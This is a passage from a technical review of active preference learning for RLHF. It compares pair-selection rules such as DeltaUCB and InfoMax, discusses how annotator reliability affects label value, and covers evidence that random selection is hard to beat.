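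All of these criteria rely on the estimate of $H$ or on the ensemble's spread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, notes that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks. Zhou and Biyik reduce the computation needed for updates by tracking uncertainty only within a small subspace of the network's parameters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels in terms of the problem's difficulty, and derives a simple greedy rule from the same analysis.

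The review also describes methods that choose the annotator along with the pair. If an annotator's reliability $\gamma$ multiplies the reward gap, the information in a label on a close pair is proportional to $\gamma^2$, so an annotator with reliability 0.2 must label 25 such pairs to match one label from an annotator with reliability 1. These methods therefore save labels by avoiding careless annotators, but they also stop collecting labels from people whose $\gamma$ is low because they have minority tastes.

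*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares several selection rules on language models. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models write responses, an ensemble of heads on a frozen network gives each response an interval for its reward, and a rule picks two responses for a language model to compare. Suppose three responses have the intervals 2.5 to 3.5 (A), 0 to 4 (B) and −1.5 to −0.5 (C). InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is A and B, because the probability that A wins could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97. The paper's own rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest possible reward gap, which is B and C.

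DeltaUCB and a related random rule did best, both for reward models and for policies, and matched or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Surprisingly, choosing pairs with large quality gaps worked better than choosing pairs for the information they would provide. Melikidze and colleagues hypothesize that the contrast between two responses matters more for training than the quality of either. Pairing the answers of a small and a large Qwen model, with no labels or uncertainty estimates, also worked for DPO, though not for training reward models. Some of the reduction in labelled data therefore probably comes from the wide gaps rather than from the uncertainty estimates.

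Their figure may not carry over to human annotators, because a language model's judgments are likely to be more consistent than those of a varied group of people. The saving is also measured only in labels, which leaves out the work of writing 30 responses to every prompt. A dataset of response pairs with wide gaps also contains few near-ties. Training on it, like removing ties, may teach a reward model to rank well but leave its probabilities overconfident.

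Other recent evidence is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-step selection rule in DPO with fresh responses from the current policy. The rule selects first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the predicted reward gap. With equal budgets, it was hard to improve on random choice using this rule. When a strong model has just written all the candidates, they are already relevant to the policy's current behavior, so a selection rule may have little to add.

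Randomly sampling the policy's own responses for annotation can also catch problems that an uncertainty score misses. If half of a policy's answers have turned into lists and every reward model in the ensemble scores them highly, selection by epistemic uncertainty will skip them because the models agree, while a random sample will send some of them to annotators.
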